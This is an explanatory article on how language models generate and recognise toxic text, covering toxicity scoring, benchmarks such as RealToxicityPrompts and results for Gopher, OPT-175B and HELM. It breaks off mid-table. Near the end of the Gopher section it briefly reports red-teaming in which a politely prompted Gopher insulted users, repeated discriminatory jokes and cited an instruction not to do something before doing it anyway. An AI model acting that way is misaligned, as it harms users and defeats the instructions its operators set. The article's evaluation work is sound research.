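# Generating and recognising toxic text: why the two go together in language models

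## Toxic text and the two jobs a language model can have with it

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. People use language models to write, as in chatbots, and to judge what others have written, as in comment moderation. A model that writes for the public should not produce toxic text, meaning insults, threats, hate speech and similar abuse, but a model that moderates has to recognise it. In 2021 the researchers who built Gopher, a DeepMind language model, argued that these two demands conflict when both models start from the same initial training. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as toxic and on how one measures the writing and the judging.

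### What counts as toxic

Most research on the subject takes its definition from Perspective API, a free online service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. A website sends the service a comment and receives a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning the comment is more likely to be toxic. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably drive someone out of the discussion. This definition is broader than that of hate speech, which attacks people for their race, religion or another such characteristic. A crude insult about a stranger's driving, for example, can be toxic without being hate speech.

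The definition depends on how a reader would react, and readers react differently. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random online comment as toxic. The pattern can reverse for text about particular groups. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that people outside the targeted groups rated content aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

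In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, and objected to its definition of toxicity. The definition assumes that toxic comments drive people away, but they cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there. They also point out that the people who labelled Jigsaw's training comments could mark a comment as toxic just for being rude, even if they didn't expect it to make anyone leave.

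The scorer also makes errors that hardly anyone would defend. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported that a sentence agreeing with the previous comment scored 32% when the writer identified as a Black woman and 3% when the writer identified as a French man. That result is older, but *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem persists. It audited Perspective API and four other commercial services by changing only the identity words in each sentence. Words for most minority groups raised the scores, LGBTQ+ words most of all, although the effect was small for some groups. Perspective API was less prone to this than its competitors. The likely cause is the training data. The audit found that in one standard collection of posts, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups were labelled as hate speech, so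 a classifier can do quite well on that collection by treating the words themselves as hateful.

Dialect causes similar problems. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts a 2019 finding that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Some of the bias came from the human raters, who labelled fewer such tweets offensive once they knew the likely dialect. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English through toxic-bert, an open classifier. The average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15 respectively. Nobody checked whether the tweets were harmless, so it is uncertain how much of that gap is bias.

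Newer moderation systems, which use large language models, have not solved this. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight of them on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 for agreement with community members, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These are deliberately hard cases, and most of the models date from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how the best current models handle ordinary abuse.

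Perspective API still works as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February. Nearly all the experiments on toxic generation from the past six years used Perspective API or a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data.

### One way of training, two jobs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

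The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and compare its prediction at each point with the token that follows. They then adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make that token a little more probable. This procedure doesn't separate good text from bad. If the data contain abusive comments, the model improves its predictions by learning the patterns in them. The data do contain such comments. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) estimated in *RealToxicityPrompts* that 4.3% of the documents used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API.

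Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to specialise it for one of the two jobs. A shop might want a generator, such as a chatbot that answers customers about late parcels and stays polite when they are rude. Its developers would fine-tune the model on helpful, polite replies. A newspaper might want a classifier that scores readers' comments before publication and sends the doubtful ones to a human moderator. Its developers would fine-tune the model on comments paired with the correct labels.

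A language model can classify text using the same next-token prediction it uses to write. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model that Chance and Chang included in their audit, is given a comment, a written policy and a question about whether the comment breaks the policy. The score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" rather than "No" as the next token. So a single base model can do both jobs, and may use the same information about toxic text in each.

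### Measuring what a model writes

The standard test of toxic generation is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built from 100,000 sentences of English web text. They scored sentences with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, because a random sample would have contained very little toxicity. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. The model being tested continues each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective API scores the continuations without the prompt. A continuation counts as toxic if it scores 0.5 or above.

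Researchers summarise the scores in several ways:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. It describes the worst case.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations counts as toxic.
- **Toxic fraction** is the share of all continuations that count as toxic.

OpenAI's GPT-3 had a toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts and 0.87 on toxic ones. Toxicity probability is the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 tries. It is easy to confuse with the share of outputs that are toxic, which can be far lower. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxic share of under 3% would be enough to produce the 0.50 figure, since 25 tries at 2.7% each give an even chance of at least one toxic output.

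All of these measures rely on a toxicity classifier to score the text, so the classifier's errors affect every generation figure. A model that writes harmless sentences about gay people will look more toxic than it is, and a model that writes politely worded contempt will look less toxic than it is. The classifier may also be less accurate on machine-written text. When three of the RealToxicityPrompts researchers rated samples of 100 texts by hand, they agreed with Perspective API on 88% of human-written documents but only 80% of GPT-2's output. The correlation between their ratings and Perspective API's scores also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65, though the samples are small.

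Researchers also disagree about what a score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability that the text is toxic. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real stream of comments. The 0.5 threshold is best treated as a convention.

Jigsaw also retrained the scorer over time, without announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023, and the number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored stored outputs from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on the same outputs. Comparisons between models are therefore much more reliable when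 one team scored them all at the same time than when the figures come from separate papers.

### Measuring what a model recognises

Tests of recognition use comments that people have already labelled as toxic or not. Researchers can get a language model to classify these comments in two ways. In few-shot prompting, they put a handful of labelled comments in the prompt, followed by the new one, and don't change the model's weights. In fine-tuning, they first train the model on many labelled comments, which is how toxic-bert was made from a general language model. Few-shot prompting relies on what the base model learned in pretraining, though a model can also fail because it handles the prompt format badly. After fine-tuning, a good score may be due as much to the labelled comments as to pretraining.

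The usual measure is AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three toxic comments score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-toxic ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The toxic comment scores higher in eight of the nine possible toxic and non-toxic pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

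F1 measures decisions at a fixed threshold. It combines precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, a threshold of 0.5 flags three comments, two of them toxic, and misses one toxic comment. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 2/3. Halving all six scores leaves the ranking unchanged, so AUC stays at 0.89, but no score reaches 0.5, so recall and F1 both drop to zero.

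In the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API reached an AUC of 0.83 on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written sentences about minority groups, but missed 75% of the hateful ones. It generally scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones, yet gave most of the hateful sentences scores too low to flag.

Unlike AUC, F1 also depends on how common toxic comments are. On a balanced set of news-site comments, Perspective API missed 21% of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the rest, so about 96% of its flags were correct. If only 2% of comments were toxic, which is more realistic for a website, about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms at the same error rates.

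Even a high AUC can be misleading if it leaves out disagreement among raters. Perspective API had an AUC of 0.97 on those news-site comments, but the auditors had kept only comments on which all the human raters agreed. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) reports that the AUC of toxicity classifiers falls from 0.95 to at most 0.73 when disagreement is counted. A classifier gives one answer per comment, so when people disagree about a comment, some of them will always think the answer is wrong.

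### Ability, tendency and recognition

A model's ability to write toxic text, its tendency to do so and its recognition of such text are separate properties. Ability is whether it can write toxic text when someone tries to make it. Tendency is how often it writes toxic text in ordinary use or on a fixed set of prompts. Recognition is how well it separates toxic from non-toxic text it is shown. An experienced human moderator, for example, can write toxic text and recognises it well, but should rarely write it.

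RealToxicityPrompts measures how readily a model produces toxic text, so a low score is only weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to write it. Gehman and colleagues further trained GPT-2 on non-toxic documents. Its toxicity probability fell from 0.33 to 0.09 with no prompt, but only from 0.88 to 0.59 with toxic prompts. The training made toxic text much rarer, but the model could still write it when prompted with toxic text. A separate program can also recognise toxic text without being able to write any, as Perspective API does when it scores text. It is harder to say whether the two abilities can be separated when a generator and a classifier inherit their information from the same base model.

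That information is dual-use, meaning it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. Knowing which words wound which people, or how a polite sentence can carry a threat, helps a person write abuse and helps a moderator catch it. In the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers sorted web documents into toxic and non-toxic sets and used the non-toxic set to train a cleaner model. They also trained a copy of the model on the toxic set, and its toxicity probability without a prompt rose to 0.93.

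People who publish data for moderation research have to allow for this. Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective API scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, and said nobody should use the archive to train models to generate hateful content. They published record identifiers and scores but left out the texts. Researchers can still use the archive to check a new classifier against Perspective. It is less helpful to someone who wants examples of abuse, although they could fetch many of the texts from the original datasets.

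## Gopher: the correlation and the argument built on it

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) presented Gopher, the largest of six models that DeepMind had trained in much the same way. Gopher has 280 billion parameters (weights), which was very large for 2021. The others have 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of web pages, books, news and code, so the differences between them come from size and the extra computing that goes with it. This makes the models good for studying the effect of size, although the largest is about forty times the size of the next largest, with none in between.

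### What the six models wrote

To measure toxic generation, Rae and colleagues took a tenth of RealToxicityPrompts, about 10,000 prompts, and had every model continue each prompt 25 times. They scored the prompts and continuations with Perspective API. Their continuations ran to 100 tokens, compared with 20 in Gehman and colleagues' paper, so figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

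In every model, more toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations. The increase was steeper in larger models, up to about 7.1 billion parameters, where the effect of size levelled off. The next model up is Gopher itself, so the evidence for the levelling off comes from two models. Even Gopher's continuations were on average less toxic than the prompts. Rae and colleagues took the trend as a sign that larger models are better able to respond "like-for-like" to their input.

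There was no such trend without a prompt. The researchers sampled 25,000 texts from each model. The average score was 0.079 for the smallest model and 0.075 for Gopher, compared with 0.098 for the training text. About 0.4% of Gopher's texts scored above 0.5, half the share in the training data.

The benchmark's usual summary figures don't clearly rise with model size either, according to the paper's appendix. The table gives toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

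| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 117 million | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 417 million | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 7.1 billion | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Gopher, 280 billion | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| 1.4 billion, trained on C4 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

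With toxic prompts, part of the reason is that this measure is already close to its maximum. If each continuation has a 10% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is already 93%. Doubling the risk to 20% only raises that to just over 99%, although the average toxicity would change a good deal. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem with models from the AI company Anthropic. Average toxicity rose smoothly with model size, but measures based on maximums and thresholds were erratic. Most continuations had low toxicity scores and a smaller group had high ones. The average rose because larger models produced more continuations in the high group, not because every continuation became slightly more toxic.

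For non-toxic prompts, Gopher scored 0.38 and the smallest model 0.37. Both scores had room to rise, so an upper limit on the score can't explain why they were so close. The finding is therefore only that larger Gopher models wrote more toxic text on average when the prompt was already toxic.

The last two rows of the table compare models of almost the same size that were trained on different data. One was trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the other, GPT-2, on pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their figures without a prompt are 0.12 and 0.42, a much wider spread than in the whole Gopher family. Rae and colleagues concluded that training data probably affects toxicity more than model size does.

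### What they recognised

To test recognition, Rae and colleagues used CivilComments, a collection of news-site comments with toxicity labels from human raters. They gave each model a prompt containing up to 20 comments, half of them toxic. They followed each comment with a question asking whether it contained "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable language", and the answer, yes or no. The comment to be judged came last, without an answer, and the probability of "yes" was the score, as in ShieldGemma. The format comes from earlier work on having models diagnose their own output. They tested 10,000 comments and did not try to find the best wording or examples, so a more careful prompt might have done better.

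The smaller models did about as well as guessing, or worse. With 20 examples, Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76, far better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers say this is still well below classifiers trained for the task. For example, the open classifier that Askell and colleagues used to score their models' output had an AUC of 0.94. Its developers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model hundreds of times smaller than Gopher, on labelled comments from a Jigsaw competition.

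Gopher's errors also differed between groups. Rae and colleagues tested how well it ranked toxic comments from the general collection above non-toxic comments that mentioned a particular group. It did poorly when the group was Muslims, which suggests that it treated mentions of Muslims as a sign of toxicity. By contrast, it tended to give toxic comments about atheists scores that were too low.

### The argument for dealing with toxicity later

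Rae and colleagues drew on both results in a short discussion of when developers should deal with the harms of language models. They thought some harms, such as leaks of private information and poor performance in some languages, call for changes to pretraining. For many others they preferred to act after pretraining, through fine-tuning, monitoring and rules for each use. Pretraining a large model is expensive, so developers do it rarely and are slow to correct mistakes made at that stage. Different uses also need different behaviour. A chatbot should avoid toxic language, but a translation program may have to reproduce it.

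The Gopher paper gives a further reason to keep toxic text in pretraining and deal with toxicity later. One language model may both write a product's replies and judge which replies are acceptable. It should write nothing toxic, but it has to be familiar with toxic text to label it accurately. Filtering toxic documents out before pretraining may therefore help the model generate replies, but it can make the model worse at classifying them. Since the two jobs share only the pretraining stage, developers can then fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each.

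The first steps of the argument are fairly safe. Developers use language models to judge the output of other language models, either to filter it or to provide a training signal. Few people dispute that a public chatbot shouldn't insult people, though the paper mentions a case where toxic behaviour was the goal. Another DeepMind team had used Gopher to write questions to provoke a chatbot version of Gopher into behaving badly.

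Rae and colleagues cite Jacob Buckman's February 2021 essay, "Fair ML tools require problematic ML models" (ML is machine learning), for the claim that a classifier needs familiarity with toxic text. The claim is plausible, but a classifier could gain that familiarity from abusive documents in pretraining or from labelled comments in fine-tuning. If the labelled comments are enough, Buckman's thesis gives developers no reason to keep abuse in the pretraining data. RoBERTa's pretraining data included ordinary web text, so the RoBERTa classifier had both sources and can't show whether labelled comments alone are enough.

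The evidence that filtering can harm a classifier is also indirect. Rae and colleagues cite *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by an overlapping team at DeepMind, which reported that reducing a model's toxicity also reduced its coverage of the language of marginalised groups. A model that predicts such language badly may well classify it badly too, but a test of prediction doesn't measure classification directly.

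The Gopher paper did not test the step about separate fine-tuning. Rae and colleagues did not try any methods for reducing toxicity by further training, so they had no generator and classifier made from the same base model to compare. They acknowledged that any particular claim that developers can best deal with a harm after pretraining is empirical, and that if the later measures fail in practice, the mistake stays in the model until someone trains the next one.

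The correlation between generating and recognising toxic text supports the idea that both draw on the same knowledge, which a model would learn by predicting abusive text. Rae and colleagues suggested that a large model's tendency to respond to toxic input with toxic text might help in building a detector.

The strength of the link between generating and recognising toxic text matters a great deal if one set of weights has to do both, with only the prompt determining which. It matters less if developers make two copies of the model, because the generator could then lose both abilities without affecting the classifier.

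The blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021) reached a similar recommendation by considering only the generator. Its writer, who worked on fine-tuning, proposed treating pretraining as the stage where a model learns knowledge and fine-tuning as the stage where it learns behaviour. A model that has never seen a racist document might still write a racist essay on request, because it has seen other essays and can generalise. The writer expected this problem to grow as models improved, making filters less effective, while fine-tuning would need fewer examples. The writer compares the choice, admittedly loosely, to raising a child to oppose racism, which involves teaching the child what racism is, and also concedes that fine-tuning is harder than filtering, since someone has to collect good examples and decide how the model should behave.

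Rae and colleagues extended their argument to other harms with one example, that developers might want both an accurate generator and a good lie detector. They reported no experiment on lie detection, and the comparison with toxicity is imperfect. Detecting false statements depends largely on knowledge of the facts, which accurate generation also requires, so these two goals conflict less than avoiding toxic text and detecting it.

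Gopher's fact-checking results suggest the same thing. Without being given evidence, Gopher told supported claims from refuted ones 78% of the time, and accuracy rose with model size. But above about a billion parameters, larger models were no better at telling refuted claims from those without enough evidence either way. Rae and colleagues inferred that larger models knew more facts but did not understand misinformation more deeply. Detecting deliberate deception may be more like detecting toxicity, since a detector might need to learn how people deceive.

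### Why size makes the correlation hard to interpret

Comparing six models of different sizes can't show why toxic generation and recognition rise together. Both may depend on knowledge of toxic text, but larger models also get better at nearly everything. Rae and colleagues found that Gopher outperformed the best of the smaller models on all but 16 of 152 tasks, and by more than a quarter on 79 of them. On a high-school reading exam, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 26%, about what guessing would score (25%), while the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 31% and Gopher 72%. Toxicity recognition followed a similar pattern. Reading scores would therefore also correlate with toxic generation across these models, but few people would conclude from this that reading comprehension depends on knowledge of toxic text.

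The small models may have failed the recognition test because they couldn't use the examples in the prompt. They had the same trouble on other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ten worked examples raised Gopher's accuracy from 29.5% to 43.7%, but the 7.1-billion-parameter model stayed at about 23%. A model that can't use the examples may score near chance on toxic comments whatever it has learned about them. Fine-tuning all six models on the same labelled comments would have reduced this problem, though the models would then have learned some of their ability to recognise toxicity from the labels.

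The generation test has a similar problem, because its toxicity scores partly reflect how closely a model follows the prompt. The Gopher paper's appendix prints continuations of a prompt that accuses a politician of bigotry. The two smallest models drifted into garbled campaign news, which Perspective API scored at 0.10 and 0.12. The 1.4-billion-parameter model continued the accusations and scored 0.59. This is only one example, but it shows how a small model can get a low toxicity score by failing to follow the prompt.

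*GLaM* (2021), a paper about another large language model, compared the model's continuations of prompts with the original human ones. The model's toxicity closely followed that of the prompt, while the human continuations became slightly less toxic as the prompts became more toxic. *GLaM* attributes that fall to the way Gehman and colleagues chose their sentences, so it doesn't show that people are more restrained. The close match between the model and its prompt still fits the paper's observation that language models are sometimes too strongly influenced by the preceding text.

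Statistical adjustment doesn't necessarily solve this. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes a regression that predicts toxicity from a model's size and whether the prompt was toxic. The regression accounts for toxic prompts getting more toxic replies, but it estimates a single effect of size for all prompts. If size matters mainly when the prompt is toxic, as in the Gopher family, a regression like this can't show it.

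The generation result is still informative, because a model can't continue abuse convincingly without having learned how abuse is written. But it is weak evidence that knowledge of toxic text in particular grows, since a model that gets better at continuing recipes and contracts will probably get better at continuing abuse too.

The two results also don't match closely across model sizes. Toxic generation rose among the smaller models and levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. Recognition was poor in the smaller models and much better in Gopher, which is larger than that. If the same knowledge drove both, they should have increased over roughly the same range of sizes. The few-shot format may have hidden what the small models knew, but in that case the recognition results are weak evidence about their knowledge.

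Some evidence from other families of models also suggests that larger ones generate more toxic text. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) tested Pythia, a set of base models that, like the Gopher models, share their training data. Models with at least a billion parameters were more toxic than the smallest, which has 70 million. The difference was fairly modest, at least 0.3 standard deviations. Gehman and colleagues, however, found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 behaved much like the other models they tested.

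The pattern is less regular in models trained to be safe. In the same multilingual study, toxicity in Meta's Llama 2-Chat models fell and then rose between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The effect of the prompt has been more persistent than any simple relationship between toxicity and size. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that more toxic input still generally led to more toxic output, although models explicitly fine-tuned against toxicity produced less of it.

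### A polite prompt changes the trend

Rae and colleagues also found a way to stop toxicity rising with model size. To make a chatbot without further training, they began each conversation with a prompt that described Gopher's role and started a sample exchange with a user. In the prompt, they told the model to be respectful, polite and inclusive. They then adapted RealToxicityPrompts into questions from a user and repeated the toxicity test with all six models.

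This time toxicity did not increase with model size. From 117 million parameters upwards it tended to fall slightly, except on the most toxic questions. On highly toxic questions, the larger models' responses stayed about as toxic as the smallest model's. The researchers suggested that larger models may be better at taking the instructions into account. The new format could explain some of the change, since a model tends to continue an unfinished sentence in the same tone but to reply to a question.

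Askell and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate family of seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. Average toxicity rose steadily with model size on both toxic and non-toxic test prompts without this assistant prompt, but tended to fall with it. On toxic test prompts, the assistant prompt made a much larger difference in models of about 12 billion parameters or more than in smaller ones.

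Besides changing the general tone of the conversation, the prompted version of that experiment had the fictional user ask the assistant to complete the sentence in a non-toxic way. The researchers also had to stop the models from writing the user's next turn, because invented expressions of thanks lowered the toxicity scores more than the prompt itself did. They used the RoBERTa classifier instead of Perspective API, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83 on the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, so the choice of scorer probably isn't responsible for the trend. The benefit was less consistent in the worst case. For toxic prompts, the polite prompt lowered expected maximum toxicity only in the larger models and raised it in the smaller ones.

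To follow the explicit request for non-toxic text, a model needs some information about which continuations would be toxic. Larger models may have followed the request better partly because they recognise toxicity better, which would mean that recognition helps a model avoid generating toxic text. But larger models are also better at using prompts in general, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

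A prompt doesn't alter a model's weights, so the Gopher that gave polite replies was the same model that classified comments with an AUC of 0.76. It could therefore write toxic replies less often than before while keeping the information it used to recognise toxic comments. This counts against treating the correlation as a fixed relationship. It also supports the practical case that Rae and colleagues were making, because it shows that developers can reduce toxic generation after pretraining and still have the original classifier available.

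Askell and colleagues also trained the effect of the prompt into the weights. They fine-tuned models to make the same predictions without the prompt as a model had made with it, a method they call context distillation. The resulting models were about as toxic as the prompted ones, especially at larger sizes. The toxicity tests covered only what the models wrote, so they don't show whether this training made the models better or worse at recognising toxic text.

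The polite version of Gopher could still write toxic text. When the other DeepMind team tested it with questions generated by Gopher, it repeated discriminatory jokes from its training data and insulted the user. In some replies it referred to an instruction not to do something and then did it anyway.

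## OPT-175B and GPT-3: comparing models trained on different data

The Gopher models shared their training data and differed in size. In 2022 Meta published a comparison of models that were similar in size but trained on different data. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented a set of models that Meta built to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3, because outside researchers couldn't get GPT-3's weights. The largest, OPT-175B, has 175 billion parameters, the same number as the largest GPT-3 model, Davinci.

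Meta trained OPT-175B on different data from GPT-3, combining books, news and web pages with a large collection of Reddit discussions, from which it kept the longest chain of comments in each thread. Zhang and colleagues describe these discussions as unmoderated and as a primary source of the data. On most standard language tasks OPT-175B did about as well as GPT-3, though it was slightly behind when the prompt included worked examples. Greater general ability, the main alternative explanation for Gopher, is therefore unlikely to explain any advantage OPT-175B might have in recognising toxic text.

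### Results on the two jobs

To test recognition, the researchers used ETHOS, a collection of online comments with hate speech labels. They asked each model whether a statement was racist or sexist. The zero-shot prompt contained no labelled examples, the one-shot prompt one, and the few-shot prompts several. The model answered yes or no, except in the multiclass version, where it could also answer "neither". They scored the answers using F1.

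| Prompt | GPT-3 Davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| One-shot | 0.616 | 0.713 |
| Few-shot, binary | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| Few-shot, multiclass | 0.672 | 0.812 |

OPT-175B was ahead every time, and it improved as the prompt supplied more examples.

To test generation, the researchers sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. OPT-175B's continuations were more toxic than those of Davinci or PaLM, a large Google model. All three models wrote more toxic text when the prompt was more toxic.

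Zhang and colleagues suspected that the Reddit data explained both results. They thought unmoderated discussions had made the model more familiar with toxic text, which raised its "propensity to generate and detect" it. They added that this "may or may not be desirable", depending on the application.

### Safety controls in the Davinci interface

The researchers also suggest another explanation for the detection scores. They could reach Davinci only through OpenAI's online interface, and they thought OpenAI might have added safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked. These controls could have interfered with Davinci's answers about hateful statements. They could also have made its continuations less toxic, although the paper doesn't mention this. The same controls could therefore explain both differences between the models, regardless of their training data.

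The PaLM result is some evidence against this, since controls on Davinci can't explain why OPT-175B was more toxic than PaLM. But PaLM differs from OPT-175B in both size and data, and the paper has no hate speech detection score for PaLM.

Other tests in the paper give the Reddit explanation mixed support. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to its counterpart, OPT-175B scored 69.5 and Davinci 67.2. The researchers again blamed Reddit. On StereoSet, a similar test, OPT-175B's stereotype score was slightly lower than Davinci's, 59.9 against 60.8. If Reddit had made the model more prejudiced in general, OPT-175B should have scored higher on both tests.

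The same paper's comparison of chatbots is more relevant to the Gopher team's proposal to deal with toxicity after pretraining. Meta made the chatbot BlenderBot 1 by taking a 2.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on Reddit and fine-tuning it on selected conversations. In a test of unsafe replies, where lower scores are better, the Reddit model scored 0.300 in safe settings and 0.450 in unsafe ones, while BlenderBot 1 scored 0.028 and 0.250. Fine-tuning thus removed much of the unsafe behaviour, though the test didn't measure how it affected the model's ability to recognise toxicity.

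### The odd score of 0.354

Davinci's few-shot binary score is much lower than its other three scores and produces the largest gap in the table, 0.405. The other gaps range from 0.039 to 0.140.

If half of the statements were hateful, a model that always answered yes would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.667. A model that answered at random would score about 0.5. A score of 0.354 would then be worse than guessing, and OPT-175B's zero-shot score would be no better than answering yes every time. The real proportion may have been different, but scores in this range are weak evidence of how well a model can recognise hateful statements.

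A model can also get a low F1 by answering no too often. With a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.25, for example, F1 is 0.353, even though the model is right about most of the statements it flags.

The multiclass result supports the same conclusion. Davinci scored 0.672 when it could also answer "neither". The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks have different numbers of possible answers, but Davinci can't have known much less about hate speech in one test than in the other. Safety controls don't explain the difference well either, since both few-shot prompts presumably contained hateful examples. The most likely cause is the prompt format. Zhang and colleagues warn that differences in prompting style and the number of examples could change results.

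OPT-175B still leads in the other three tests without the 0.354, so that figure affects the size of its advantage but not which model leads.

### What two models can prove

Even if all the scores were reliable, comparing two models would provide only weak evidence for a correlation. If toxic generation and recognition were unrelated, the same model would still come out ahead on both about half the time. OPT-175B and GPT-3 also differ in more than their data. For instance, Meta's training run had at least 35 manual restarts and several unplanned changes to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the weights. Testing the Reddit explanation directly would require training the same model with and without the Reddit discussions, which Meta did not do.

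A separate team tested both models again, along with 28 others, in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM benchmark. The team measured recognition on CivilComments, the collection of news-site comments that the Gopher team used. OPT-175B no longer had an advantage in recognition. Its accuracy was 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, and Davinci's was at most 53.2%.

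The same was true of its higher toxicity. The table combines the accuracy figures with the toxic fractions that Pozzobon and colleagues obtained when they rescored HELM's stored outputs in April 2023, so the toxic fractions all come from the same version of Perspective API.

| Model | Accuracy on CivilComments | Toxic fraction, non-toxic prompts | Toxic fraction, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
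| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 66.8% | 2.5% | 10.1% |
| Anthropic-LM, 52 billion | 61.0% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | about 61% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| TNLG v2, 530 billion | 60.1% | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | at most 53.2% | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| Cohere xlarge, 52 billion | at most 53.2% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| OPT-175B | 50.2% | 2.4% | 8.1% |

The first four models were the only ones to recognise toxic text with more than 60% accuracy. On toxic prompts, they produced toxic text about as often as Davinci, whose accuracy was barely better than guessing. YaLM had the highest toxic fraction on toxic prompts, 15.7% in HELM's original scoring, but its accuracy was no higher than 55%. How often these models produced toxic text was not clearly correlated with how well they recognised it.

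The Cohere model's unusually low figures are probably an artefact of how HELM counted repeated texts. HELM requested five continuations per prompt, but with its settings some companies' interfaces were likely to return the same text five times. HELM counted identical toxic texts once but still divided by five. If all five continuations were always the same, the true share on toxic prompts would be five times the reported 1.8%, or 9%, similar to the other models' shares.

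The recognition figures have problems too, because HELM used at most five examples per prompt and its results depended heavily on the prompt's format. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when it judged each ending separately and 30.2% when the prompt listed them all together. Its 50.2% accuracy on toxic comments may therefore reflect a badly suited prompt rather than an inability to recognise toxicity. HELM doesn't refute the Reddit explanation, but it shows that neither of OPT-175B's differences from Davinci appears reliably when the test changes.

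### Is it size or data?

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, looked at generation alone and asked whether larger models are more toxic when trained on the same English text. They tested five models, with between 126 million and 530 billion parameters, on every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts.

| Parameters | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Average accuracy on nine language tasks |
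|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 48% | 88% | 46.7% |
| 357 million | 58% | 49% | 90% | 50.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 51% | 90% | 54.3% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 50% | 89% | 60.0% |
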